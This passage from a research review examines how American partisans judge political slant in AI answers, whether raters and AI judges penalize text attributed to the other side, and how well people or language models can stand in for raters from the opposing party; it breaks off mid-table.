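Westwood, Grimmer and Hall divided people by party and asked about bias instead of approval. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans each made 18 judgments, 180,126 in total, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. They said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then which direction the bias went, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

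The questions presented two options evenly. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one that asked whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it was. Any slant participants saw therefore probably came more from the answers than from loaded questions.

Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about which way AI models' answers leaned. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They disagreed more about the size of the slant, which Republicans saw as stronger than Democrats did. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

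For example, in an answer about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or possible deterrence. Participants judged the answer left-leaning. This is a reasonable description of the text, and even readers who support abolition could agree with it.

Democrats saw a lean towards their own side in the answers. If they had only been projecting their loyalties, they would have complained of answers that favoured Republicans, so much of the perceived slant seems to come from the text. Perceptions also varied by model. Fox Business reports that participants saw a lean towards Democrats on 27 of 30 topics for OpenAI's o3 and no lean on the other three. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw no lean on 21 topics, a lean towards Democrats on six and towards Republicans on three.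 It is harder to explain why the parties differed in how much slant they saw. Republicans may be oversensitive to liberal arguments, Democrats may take some liberal assumptions for granted, or both, and the study has no neutral reader who could settle the matter.

The team repeated the evaluation with newer models in late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in an essay, *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did, but both gave their best ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

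Grok was the most left-leaning model in that evaluation, whereas Stray and colleagues found almost no average lean in its answers. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the teams tested different versions of Grok with different questions, and slant is not the same as approval. An answer that refuses to discuss abortion may favour neither side but still annoy people on both, and an answer that leans slightly left can win wide approval because it is clear and polite.

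### What a neutrality prompt changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested the simple remedy of instructing the models to be neutral. The models then used more words such as "complex" and "balance". One Google model's answer on the death penalty acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Harrison reports that participants found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them and to consider using the model.

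The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived left-wing slant, particularly among Republicans. Republicans had initially seen more slant, so this should have brought the two parties' perceptions closer. The researchers did this by changing the answers, without correcting anyone's beliefs about the other party. Some of the disagreement in a rater pool may therefore come from the responses developers show raters, and a different set of responses would reduce it.

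The remedy has drawbacks, which Hall acknowledges. People may judge a wrong answer neutral or a factual one biased. The study focused on topics where values matter more than facts, so it gives little guidance on questions with a correct answer. A neutral tone can also favour the status quo, which some users will see as a bias.

### From approval to preference labels

Stray and colleagues provide strong evidence that people who disagree on an issue disagree less about AI answers on it. Everyone in one group disagreed with everyone in the other on the issue, yet the groups' average approval differed by only 0.01 for balanced answers and by at most 0.12 for default answers. Anyone predicting these participants' ratings from their opinions on abortion or gun control would have expected far more disagreement.

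Training on comparisons could bring some of the conflict back. Conservatives gave their highest approval to the conservative argument on 85% of the issues, and liberals gave theirs to the liberal argument on 70%. On average, each side preferred its own argument to the balanced answer by only 0.06, but a preference label usually records only which answer won, not by how much. If raters had to choose between the conservative argument and the balanced answer, many conservatives might narrowly choose the argument, while liberals, who scored the two 0.48 and 0.69, would mostly choose the balanced answer. The labels would then show a sharp split even though both sides liked the balanced answer.

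Other pairs would show almost no split. Both sides gave the balanced answer a higher average score than Grok's default, so most raters on each side would probably choose it. The same people could look sharply divided or largely united depending on which responses a developer paired. The size of the split in either case is unknown because the participants never made these choices. Westwood and colleagues did use pairs, but they asked which answer was more biased, not which was better.

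### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from American participants and concerns American issues. Stray and colleagues recruited online volunteers. Hall describes his team's respondents as a representative sample, but Shibu reports that they were people who used AI, who may be more tolerant of its answers than the general public. Professional raters work under long instructions and judge many responses, while Stray's participants each saw only four. Stray's participants also stated their own position just before reading, which may have made them more partisan than raters who go straight to the text.

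Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results for particular products are out of date, although the general lean seems to have lasted. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six newer models, most of which took left-leaning positions. But the results depend heavily on the format of the answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated that test and got similar results with the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit. Without the word limit, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. Stray and colleagues allowed about 150 words, which leaves room for a second point of view. Raters who compared much shorter answers might disagree more.

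Participants in both studies also read fixed texts, whereas a chatbot can adapt its answers to the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from a test with 160 ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterm elections. In the test, turning on the chatbot's memory moved its answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is small, but it means that when companies collect feedback inside their products, a Democrat and a Republican who both approve of the chatbot's answer to a question may have read slightly different answers.

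The largest gap in the evidence concerns false polarization. None of the seven statements in Stray's survey covered what people on the other side would approve of, and Westwood and colleagues do not appear to have asked about this either. The two studies therefore show how far apart people are when they judge AI answers, but not how far apart they think they are. A liberal who rated a balanced answer on gun control 0.75 might have guessed that conservatives would hate it, or might have guessed correctly that many would like it too. If a survey like Stray's included one more question, researchers could compare each side's guesses with the other side's actual ratings of the same text.

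## Do raters mark down content they attribute to the other side?

Participants in both evaluations of AI answers judged texts without knowing which model had written them. But people often know, or think they know, where a text comes from, and this can affect how they judge it.

One Austrian election manifesto says "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Readers who think the Greens wrote this may take it as a promise to admit more people, while readers who think the radical right wrote it may take it as a promise to admit fewer. Others may understand it the same way in both cases but like it less coming from a party they oppose. Misreading and disapproval can both produce a source penalty, meaning a lower rating for the same words, but they need different remedies because clearer wording would help only with misreading.

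### How party labels change what a text seems to say

Political scientists often employ coders to sort manifesto sentences by the position each expresses, which is close to what raters do when they judge whether a response is slanted. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017) tested whether a party's name changes the result. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed all party names from 200 statements about immigration in Austrian manifestos. They randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the radical-right Freedom Party or no party. Ten coders each judged every statement as positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

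Coders were more likely to call a statement positive if it carried the Greens' name and negative if it carried the Freedom Party's. The names of the two mainstream parties made no measurable difference.

In Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix, where higher values mean a more pro-immigration code, the coefficient is −0.46 for the Freedom Party and +0.63 for the Greens. The published abstract reverses the Freedom Party result, saying coders were *less* likely to choose the anti-immigration category for the radical right. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) reanalysed the data in *LLMs as annotators* and found effects in the same direction as the appendix. They estimated that the Greens' name nearly tripled the odds of a more favourable code and the Freedom Party's name roughly halved them.

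The abstract also suggests that coders relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous. This is plausible because a clear statement leaves less room for interpretation, but the appendix supports it only weakly. The effects of party names on ambiguous statements did not differ significantly from their effects on clearly negative ones.

The coders were reporting what each statement meant, not whether they liked it, so their answers are not evidence of hostility. They may have been using what they knew about the parties, which would often make the coding of real manifestos more accurate. That knowledge misled them here because the researchers had assigned the party names at random.

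Raters could make the same mistake when judging which way a response leans. Someone who believes that a company is left-wing may rate a neutral sentence from its model as left-wing. The experiment had only ten coders and covered one divisive topic in one country, so it can't show how often this would happen in a large American rater pool.

### Language models react to labels too

AI judges now supply some preference labels, so it also matters whether naming a source changes their judgments. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the Austrian statements and instructions to two OpenAI models and two Meta models. Each model judged every statement with each party's name and with no party named, and repeated the whole task ten times.

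| Party named | Effect on human coders | Effect on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 |

(These are coefficients from ordered logistic regressions. A positive number means that the name made a favourable code more likely than no name did.)

All four party names shifted the models' answers, including the two that had no measurable effect on the human coders. The coefficients probably overstate the difference between models and people, because this type of regression gives larger coefficients when answers are more consistent, and the models' answers were very consistent. But the models' answers also changed in a different pattern from the human coders'. When GPT-4o had labelled a statement neutral without a party name, adding the Social Democrats' name changed its answer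 to positive in 18% of cases and never to negative. Human coders switched to positive and negative at similar rates, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a reaction to the party.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. The topic mattered more than this instruction. The party the researchers named made no systematic difference on 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of which were about less divisive issues. The four models are now old, so these results justify testing current AI judges but don't measure their bias.

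A source's nationality can also affect how a text is rated. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics. They presented each text without a source and with nine different ones, including people of various nationalities and other AI models, which produced 192,000 judgments. Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Attributing the same texts to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. On international relations, it fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and less than 5 for the other two.

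DeepSeek Reasoner is a Chinese model, so favouring one's own side can't explain why it had the largest drop. The drop may instead reflect a mismatch between a text's argument and the views expected of its author. For example, the model gave a text supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle, so the low score apparently didn't come from misreading the argument. A human rater might similarly mark down a defence of abortion rights from a conservative organization.

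### Partisan fact-checkers on Birdwatch

Volunteers on Birdwatch, Twitter's pilot programme for fact-checking by users, marked tweets as misleading and rated whether other volunteers' notes on tweets were helpful. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that partisanship predicted both kinds of judgment better than the content of the tweets or notes did. Volunteers were more likely to write negative evaluations of political opponents' tweets and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

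Birdwatch was not an experiment, so this apparent source penalty could have other explanations. Conservatives and liberals write different tweets, and volunteers chose which ones to evaluate. A liberal who flags only conservative tweets may be marking them down because conservatives wrote them, but may also be flagging tweets that really are misleading while ignoring misleading tweets by liberals. Professional fact-checkers largely agreed with a sample of the flags, which suggests that many of the flagged tweets were misleading. But checking flagged tweets can't show how many equally misleading ones the volunteers let pass.

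Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, proposed that people can want both to hurt the other side and to be accurate. If so, they should be most likely to flag posts that are both false and politically unwelcome. The researchers showed 2,380 Americans a feed of true, false and non-political headlines and asked them to flag any they believed were false and explain why. They also analysed data from Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch.

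People who were more politically motivated flagged content in a more partisan way, but they were at least as good as others at telling false content from true. On Community Notes, they also contributed more. A developer who removed the most partisan raters from a pool to reduce bias might therefore lose careful work too.

This result may not carry over directly to preference labelling, for two reasons. First, volunteers can skip their own side's errors and still be right about everything they flag, whereas paid raters have to judge whatever the developer assigns them. Second, people can check a headline against the facts, but they can't check whether a rater was right to prefer one answer about the morality of abortion, so a developer can't tell whether a strongly partisan rater is also discerning.

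### Warnings about a chatbot's politics

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) randomly varied what people heard about an AI model. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

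Before the conversation, one group saw no message. Another read that the model might have biases, which AI companies try to correct, but did not learn their direction. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. One of these groups also received a stronger version of the warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

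| Message before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Milder warning of opposing bias | 0.93 points | 23% |
| Stronger warning of opposing bias | 0.86 points | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the stronger warning is 16% to 40%. That warning also reduced the share of participants who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the message that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured, so participants were responding to the side and not just to the word "bias".

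Participants who received the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the others but were no more dismissive. They also rated the chatbot about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive, which is the result closest to what a feedback rater does.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warnings led people to defend their party's side. If so, the effects should be largest among committed partisans and people who strongly distrust the other party, but the researchers found no significant difference for either group. Many participants may simply have trusted a source less after hearing that it was biased against them. The motive makes little difference to the labels in training data, but it matters more for choosing a remedy, since a rater who doubts a source's reliability may respond to evidence that it is reliable.

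The experiment can't measure the size of a source penalty as defined here, because participants did not all read the same text. ChatGPT responded to what they wrote, so those who argued back received different answers. The warnings also described the source as biased, whereas a plain label would only have stated its politics.

### Fact-checking bots from the left and right

People paid much less attention to a chatbot's politics in another recent experiment. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, check the headlines with a chatbot, and then rate them again. One bot had a left-leaning persona and mostly left-leaning news sources, and another had a right-leaning persona and sources. The researchers did not describe the bots as liberal or conservative,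 but participants saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and the citations had blue or red markers.

Participants mostly followed the verdict, whichever bot gave it. In the part of the study where everyone used both bots, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. How politically distant the bot seemed mattered only for true headlines that were also politically distant from the participant. For example, a liberal reading a true headline that favoured Republicans would tend to gain less trust in it if the bot also seemed conservative.

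This is evidence against a large, general source penalty, but the test has some weaknesses. The bots differed in their wording and citations as well as their apparent politics. Participants also reported their view of the bots' politics only after using them, so someone who disliked a verdict might have concluded that the bot was on the other side. Grouping participants by the bots' intended politics avoids the second problem, and the effect on true headlines was again very small.

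In the other part of the study, participants could choose a bot, and 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People can evidently prefer a source from their own side and still believe a correction from the other. Preference labels also record choices, so they may reflect a bias toward like-minded sources that trust ratings would not capture. But these participants chose a bot before reading its answers, whereas raters choose between texts they have already read.

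The two chatbot experiments may have produced different results because one gave a stronger political cue. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, while He and colleagues left participants to work out the bots' politics. The tasks also differed, and it is easier to accept a cited correction to one headline than to give up a belief about how the economy works. Raters might therefore mark answers down less for their source when comparing answers to factual questions than when comparing moral arguments, though neither experiment tested this.

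### Splitting a partisan gap into its parts

Partisans can disagree widely about which posts to remove without judging posts from the other side much more harshly. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 2,564 people decided whether to remove posts such as Holocaust denial and false claims about vaccines. The researchers varied several details about the account, including its owner's partisanship, but these had little or no effect. Respondents cared more about how serious the consequences were and whether the person had done it before. Yet *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) reports that the same study found a 30% partisan difference over removing Holocaust denial.

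Appel and her co-authors developed a way to split such a gap into three parts:

- The **fact gap** comes from different beliefs about whether the content is true.
- **Party promotion** is a willingness to leave false content online when it helps one's own party.
- The **preference gap** comes from different views about removing false content in general, whichever party it helps.

The researchers surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a panel designed to represent American adults. Each person saw two false political headlines, one favouring their own party and one favouring the other. The researchers tried to eliminate the fact gap by telling respondents that fact-checkers had established that both headlines were false. Respondents then said whether the social media company should remove each headline.

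| False headline | Democrats who would remove it | Republicans who would remove it | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Republicans | 75% | 34% | 41 points |
| Favours Democrats | 64% | 34% | 30 points |

Democrats were 11 points less willing to remove a false headline that helped their own party than one that helped Republicans, which is evidence of party promotion. Republicans made no such distinction. But Democrats were at least 30 points more willing than Republicans to remove either kind of headline, and most of that gap reflected a general disagreement about removal. Across all the headlines, 65% of Republicans considered removal censorship, compared with 29% of Democrats.

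Appel and colleagues used this regression to separate party promotion from the preference gap:

Y = γ_D·D + γ_R·R + β_D·(D × H_D) + β_R·(R × H_R) + ε

Y is 1 if the respondent would remove the headline and 0 otherwise. D and R indicate whether the respondent is a Democrat or a Republican, H_D and H_R indicate which party the headline favours, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The γ terms are each party's willingness to remove headlines that favour the other side, 0.75 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. The difference between them is the preference gap. The β terms are the change in each party's answer when the headline favours its own side. β_D is −0.11 and β_R is about zero.

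The statement about fact-checkers did not fully close the fact gap. Respondents still rated 20% of the headlines as accurate, and people in both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only those who agreed that a headline was false. The preference gap stayed the same, and party promotion among Democrats shrank slightly.

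They also estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 62% of Democrats' reluctance to remove headlines that favoured their party. This estimate is less reliable because it assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed. Even so, it shows that an observer could easily mistake a difference in beliefs for favouritism.

Partisans may differ in their preferences about content removal without differing in deep moral values, because people may adopt their leaders' position and come to hold it sincerely. Appel and colleagues cite research from about 15 years earlier that found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans. If that pattern has reversed, at least part of today's gap probably comes from changing political messages.

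A similar split would be useful for AI responses. If Democrats and Republicans choose different answers to a question about abortion, they may disagree about the medical facts or about what a good answer should include. Some may also favour a response because it makes their party look good. This motive is like party promotion. It resembles a source penalty, but it depends on whom the text helps rather than who wrote it.

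### What happens when raters see no source

Raters for model training rarely see a source, so any source penalty in their labels must depend on a guess about it. That guess will probably have less effect than an explicit warning like DiGiuseppe and Robison's. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party.

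A general suspicion of AI would also have little effect on preference labels, because it would apply to both responses. Suppose a conservative rater thinks all chatbots are liberal and mentally deducts one point from everything they write. A response worth 4 points becomes a 3, and one worth 3 becomes a 2, but the rater still chooses the first, so the label doesn't change. If the rater scored single responses instead, every score would be a point lower.

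If conservatives mark down AI text in general, they probably do so only slightly, because Stray's participants knew they were rating AI text and conservatives still approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did.

A penalty for content from the other side can change a preference label if a rater thinks the two responses come from different political sources. One response might refer to "reproductive justice" and the other to "the unborn child". An opponent of abortion may reject the first because they disagree with its argument or because the phrase makes them think a liberal activist wrote it, and the label would be the same in both cases.

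More labels of this kind would not separate the two explanations, since the words that express the argument also reveal its likely source. Asking raters for their reasons might help a little, but people don't always know why they dislike a text. Asking them to guess the source could also mislead, since they may attribute an argument to the other side because they dislike it.

### An experiment that could separate content from source

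None of these studies randomly assigned political sources to fixed AI responses and had members of both parties choose between the responses. Researchers could do this with pairs of responses to contested moral questions, keeping the wording the same for everyone. They would randomly attribute one response in each pair to a left-leaning organization, a right-leaning organization or no source, and always leave the other unlabeled.

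These invented results are for pairs in which the labelled response makes a mildly liberal argument.

| Label on the liberal response | Democrats choosing it | Republicans choosing it | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Left-leaning organization | 63% | 28% | 35 points |
| Right-leaning organization | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The left label makes Republicans 12 points less likely to choose the response (their source penalty) and Democrats 3 points more likely, which widens the partisan gap by 15 points. The right label narrows the gap, mainly because Democrats penalize a response they would otherwise have liked. Source penalties therefore exaggerate disagreement when the label matches the politics of the text, but can hide it when the two conflict.

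A simple regression can summarize the results:

choice = a + g·R + l·L + c·C + p·(R × L) + q·(R × C) + error

R is 1 for a Republican rater and 0 for a Democrat. L is 1 when the response has the left label, and C is 1 when it has the right label. The coefficient g is the Republican rating minus the Democratic rating when there is no label, which is −20 points in the example. The interaction p is the left label's effect on Republicans minus its effect on Democrats, which is −15 points. The interaction q is the same difference for the right label, which is +12 points.

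The interactions are necessary because a political label might lower support among raters of both parties. If the left label lowered support by 5 points in each party, the ratings would change but the partisan gap would not, and p would be zero. A non-zero p could still come from a penalty in one party, a bonus in the other or both. Comparing each party's choices with and without labels would show which.

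The researchers would also need to check whether the labels changed how people understood the responses. They could show the same labelled responses to a separate group of raters and ask what position each response takes. If Republicans saw a more radical argument under the left label, misreading would explain at least part of the penalty. If they described the argument the same way under every label but still chose it less often, disapproval of the source would be a better explanation. A separate group matters because asking raters about slant could make them think more about politics when they choose.

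To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 3,100 judgments for each combination of party and label, or nearly 19,000 in total. This assumes independent judgments, so the number would be somewhat higher if each rater judged several pairs. Detecting a 10-point interaction would require about a quarter as many judgments. The study is feasible, since Stray's participants read almost 30,000 responses.

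Even this experiment would measure reactions to known sources, while most raters have to guess the source. It could help to tell another randomly assigned group that the developers had instructed a model to argue each position, as Stray and colleagues did for their one-sided answers. The argument in a response would then not reveal its author's politics. If Republicans in this group chose the liberal response more often than Republicans who saw no label, those who saw no label were probably penalizing the source they had guessed. If the two groups chose it equally often, and the first group believed the explanation, Republicans were more likely objecting to the argument itself.

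## Can raters, or models playing them, judge on the other side's behalf?

Vicarious annotation asks raters to guess other people's labels, whereas raters who guess where a response came from do so unprompted. The main reason to use it is to save money. A developer with many Democratic raters and few Republican ones could recruit more Republicans, or could ask the Democrats how a Republican would label each item. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) explain that a project needs fewer raters from one group if another group can represent its opinions, but has to recruit from every group if none can represent another.

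Raters may also have to guess the views of an unspecified group, for example when instructions ask for the answer that "most people" would find fair. These guesses are harder to check than guesses about Republicans, because nobody knows which people the rater had in mind.

### Guessing what would offend the other party

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test. Its dataset, VOICED, contains 2,310 YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 cover politics in general, 600 contain the word "gun" and 600 contain "abortion". About 20 American online workers rated each comment, including at least six Republicans, six Democrats and six Independents. The researchers set this quota after a pilot whose rater pool was mostly Democratic.

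Each rater said whether a comment was offensive to them, then whether they thought it would offend someone from each of the other two groups. A Democrat therefore gave one first-person label and two guesses, one about Republicans and one about Independents. The researchers took the majority vote of each group's labels and guesses and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

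κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comments that both groups labeled the same way, and p_e is the share they would match on by chance, given how often each group says "offensive". Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If both groups call half the comments offensive, they would match on 50% by chance, so matching on 70% gives a kappa of 0.40.

When raters judged the general comments for themselves, agreement between political groups was moderate at best. Kappa was 0.34 between Republicans and Democrats, 0.39 between Republicans and Independents, and 0.43 between Democrats and Independents. Republicans and Democrats seem to have had somewhat different standards. Republicans found 94% of the comments containing one common swear word offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. Democrats objected to some comments without profanity that Republicans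 accepted, such as one that played down deaths from covid.

The guesses were no more accurate than this first-person agreement would suggest:

| Who guessed | About whom | Kappa between the guesses and the group's real labels | Kappa between the guessers' own labels and the group's real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
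| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting others and the hardest for others to predict. The last column shows a more basic problem, which is that a developer who paid for these guesses would have gained almost nothing over using raters' own labels. Democrats' guesses about what would offend Republicans predicted Republicans' labels hardly any better than Democrats' own labels did, and Independents' guesses about Republicans were slightly worse than their own labels.

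### When the guessers agree and are wrong

Democrats' and Independents' guesses about what offends Republicans matched each other better (0.49) than either matched what Republicans actually said (0.37 and 0.35). Raters who share a stereotype will agree with each other, though developers often treat agreement as a sign of good data. A pool of Democrats and Independents would have given fairly consistent labels for "offensive to Republicans", and developers could not have detected the error from those labels alone.

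The comments about abortion are a more extreme example. Republicans' and Independents' guesses about how Democrats would label them agreed with each other at 0.57, the highest score in the study, but their agreement with Democrats' real labels was −0.05 and 0.00, no better than chance.

Some of this apparent error is probably noise, because each majority vote came from only about six or seven people. When Pandita and colleagues reanalysed VOICED, they found that individual Republicans hardly agreed with one another about what offended them. Their score was 0.139 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with many raters. If individuals agree at a level ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how well the average of k raters would match the average of k others from the same group:

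expected match = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.139 and k = 6, a second panel of six Republicans would probably have agreed with the first at only about 0.49, so a score of 0.37 for Democrats' guesses is less bad than it looks. But noise also lowers the agreement between two sets of guesses, and Democrats' and Independents' guesses still agreed at 0.49. The two groups therefore seem likely to share some error about Republicans, though less than the raw scores suggest.

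The results for comments about guns are harder to interpret. Kappa was close to zero for every pair of groups, including pairs that agreed reasonably well on other comments and pairs guessing about the same third group. Political disagreement can't easily explain such low values across all pairs. Possibly almost all the gun comments got the same label, in which case kappa can be near zero even if the groups usually match. The general comments also included many clear cases, because the researchers chose a third that automated classifiers almost unanimously flagged and a third that they almost unanimously passed. The researchers selected the gun and abortion comments by keyword, so those sets may have contained fewer clear cases.

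### Inaccurate guesses are not always exaggerated

If Democrats exaggerate how easily Republicans take offence, their guesses should flag too many comments. Kappa can't show whether this happened, because it treats errors in both directions alike. Suppose that 50 out of 100 comments offend Republicans, and three invented groups of raters try to guess which:

| Type of error | Comments flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Kappa |
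|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much offence | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Too little offence | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Right amount, wrong comments | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |

Only the first group exaggerates. The second group thinks Republicans are more tolerant than they are, and the third misunderstands what bothers them.

The kappas in VOICED therefore show that partisans guess inaccurately, but not that they overestimate offence. Weerasooriya and colleagues give one example of overestimation, in which Republicans wrongly expected Independents to be offended by a profane comment calling for Donald Trump's imprisonment, but one example can't establish a pattern. The dataset records every rater's labels and politics, so a researcher could settle the question by comparing how many comments each group flagged with how many the others expected it to flag.

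### Independents as stand-ins

Pandita and colleagues used VOICED to test which groups could stand in for others. They compared the majority vote of one group's guesses with the majority vote of the target group's own labels, again using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Who guessed | About Democrats | About Republicans | About Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | – | 0.247 | 0.268 |
| Republicans | 0.330 | – | 0.323 |
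| Independents | 0.353 | 0.354 | – |

Independents predicted each party's answers better than the opposing party did. They also agreed most with other groups when everyone answered for themselves. Pandita and colleagues suggest that Independents may include fewer people with extreme views, who react strongly to mildly offensive comments.

Democrats were the worst guessers in the reanalysis, whereas Republicans were the worst in the original study. The rankings probably differ because the original used only the general comments, while the reanalysis used all of the same dataset. If the ranking of the parties depends on the mix of topics, it is not a sound basis for deciding whom to recruit. The advantage of Independents is more consistent, although Democrats predicted Republicans slightly better than Independents did on the general comments.

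Pandita and colleagues also repeated the analysis after removing 25 raters with low quality scores. Independents still scored higher than the opposing party, with 0.418 against 0.331 for Democrats and 0.393 against 0.283 for Republicans. Nearly all the agreement scores rose, but this does not show that the remaining labels were better, because raters get higher quality scores when they agree with other raters. The filter could also have removed careful raters with unusual opinions. The researchers also warn against taking their significance tests at face value, since filtering added and removed about as many significant results as chance would.

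The researchers conclude that Independents can approximate the views of both parties when money is short. A score of about 0.35 is weak support for that, even allowing for noise. They also warn that raters outside a group may miss coded insults aimed at it. The savings may also be small. VOICED paid raters ten cents per comment, so getting six actual Republicans' opinions of a comment cost 60 cents. Specialist raters cost far more and conservatives can be harder to find, but a developer who recruits conservatives gets their real opinions.

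All of this evidence is about whether YouTube comments offend Americans. Neither study tested how well raters guess the other side's judgments when they compare two polite AI answers and decide which one explains a position fairly. They may guess better on that task, or they may guess worse because an unfair summary is harder to notice than a swear word.

### Language models as substitute raters

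A developer could also cheaply ask a language model to play the missing Republicans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times each. A full set of answers to 27 questions about immigration and ethics cost between half a cent and one cent per simulated person. The model estimated average opinions moderately well, but understated how much people differed and distorted which opinions tended to go together.

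Unlike that study, American studies have looked at political parties. Two from 2025 found serious problems, although the models they tested are now old.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political issues, such as abortion and defence spending. They compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey, had placed themselves. They also compared them with where human respondents had placed the parties. To measure exaggeration, they used a formula that can be written as:

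predicted Republican position = R + γ(R − D)

R and D are the average positions of actual Republicans and Democrats, so γ is the overshoot as a share of the real gap between them. A γ of 0 means no exaggeration, and a γ of 1 means the guess places Republicans twice as far from the Democratic average as they really are. Human guesses averaged 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, so all six exaggerated more than people did.

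The researchers also tested the models on a questionnaire about the five moral foundations. Five models had a positive γ, although Llama 2's was close to zero. The exception was Llama 3 8B, at −0.33. This questionnaire had no human guesses for comparison, so the results can't show whether models stereotype partisans' morals more than people do.

Two features of the comparison may have made the models seem to exaggerate more on political issues than they did. First, the models placed "the Republican Party", while the survey respondents placed themselves, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. The human guesses were also about the parties, so this does not explain why the models exaggerated more than people. Second, the survey data pooled respondents from many decades, while the models' answers probably reflected the parties of recent years. If the parties have moved apart,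 this would make the models' answers look too extreme compared with both the respondents' own positions and the human guesses.

### Too much alike

Portraying the members of each party as too similar can also exaggerate disagreement. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had models answer surveys as invented Democrats and Republicans. One survey asked people to rate the members of both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The researchers measured how much more favourably a party's own members rated it than its opponents did.

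One method used GPT-4o, which first wrote expert-style reflections on each persona and then predicted its answers.

| Measure | Real people, Democrats | GPT-4o, Democrats | Real people, Republicans | GPT-4o, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
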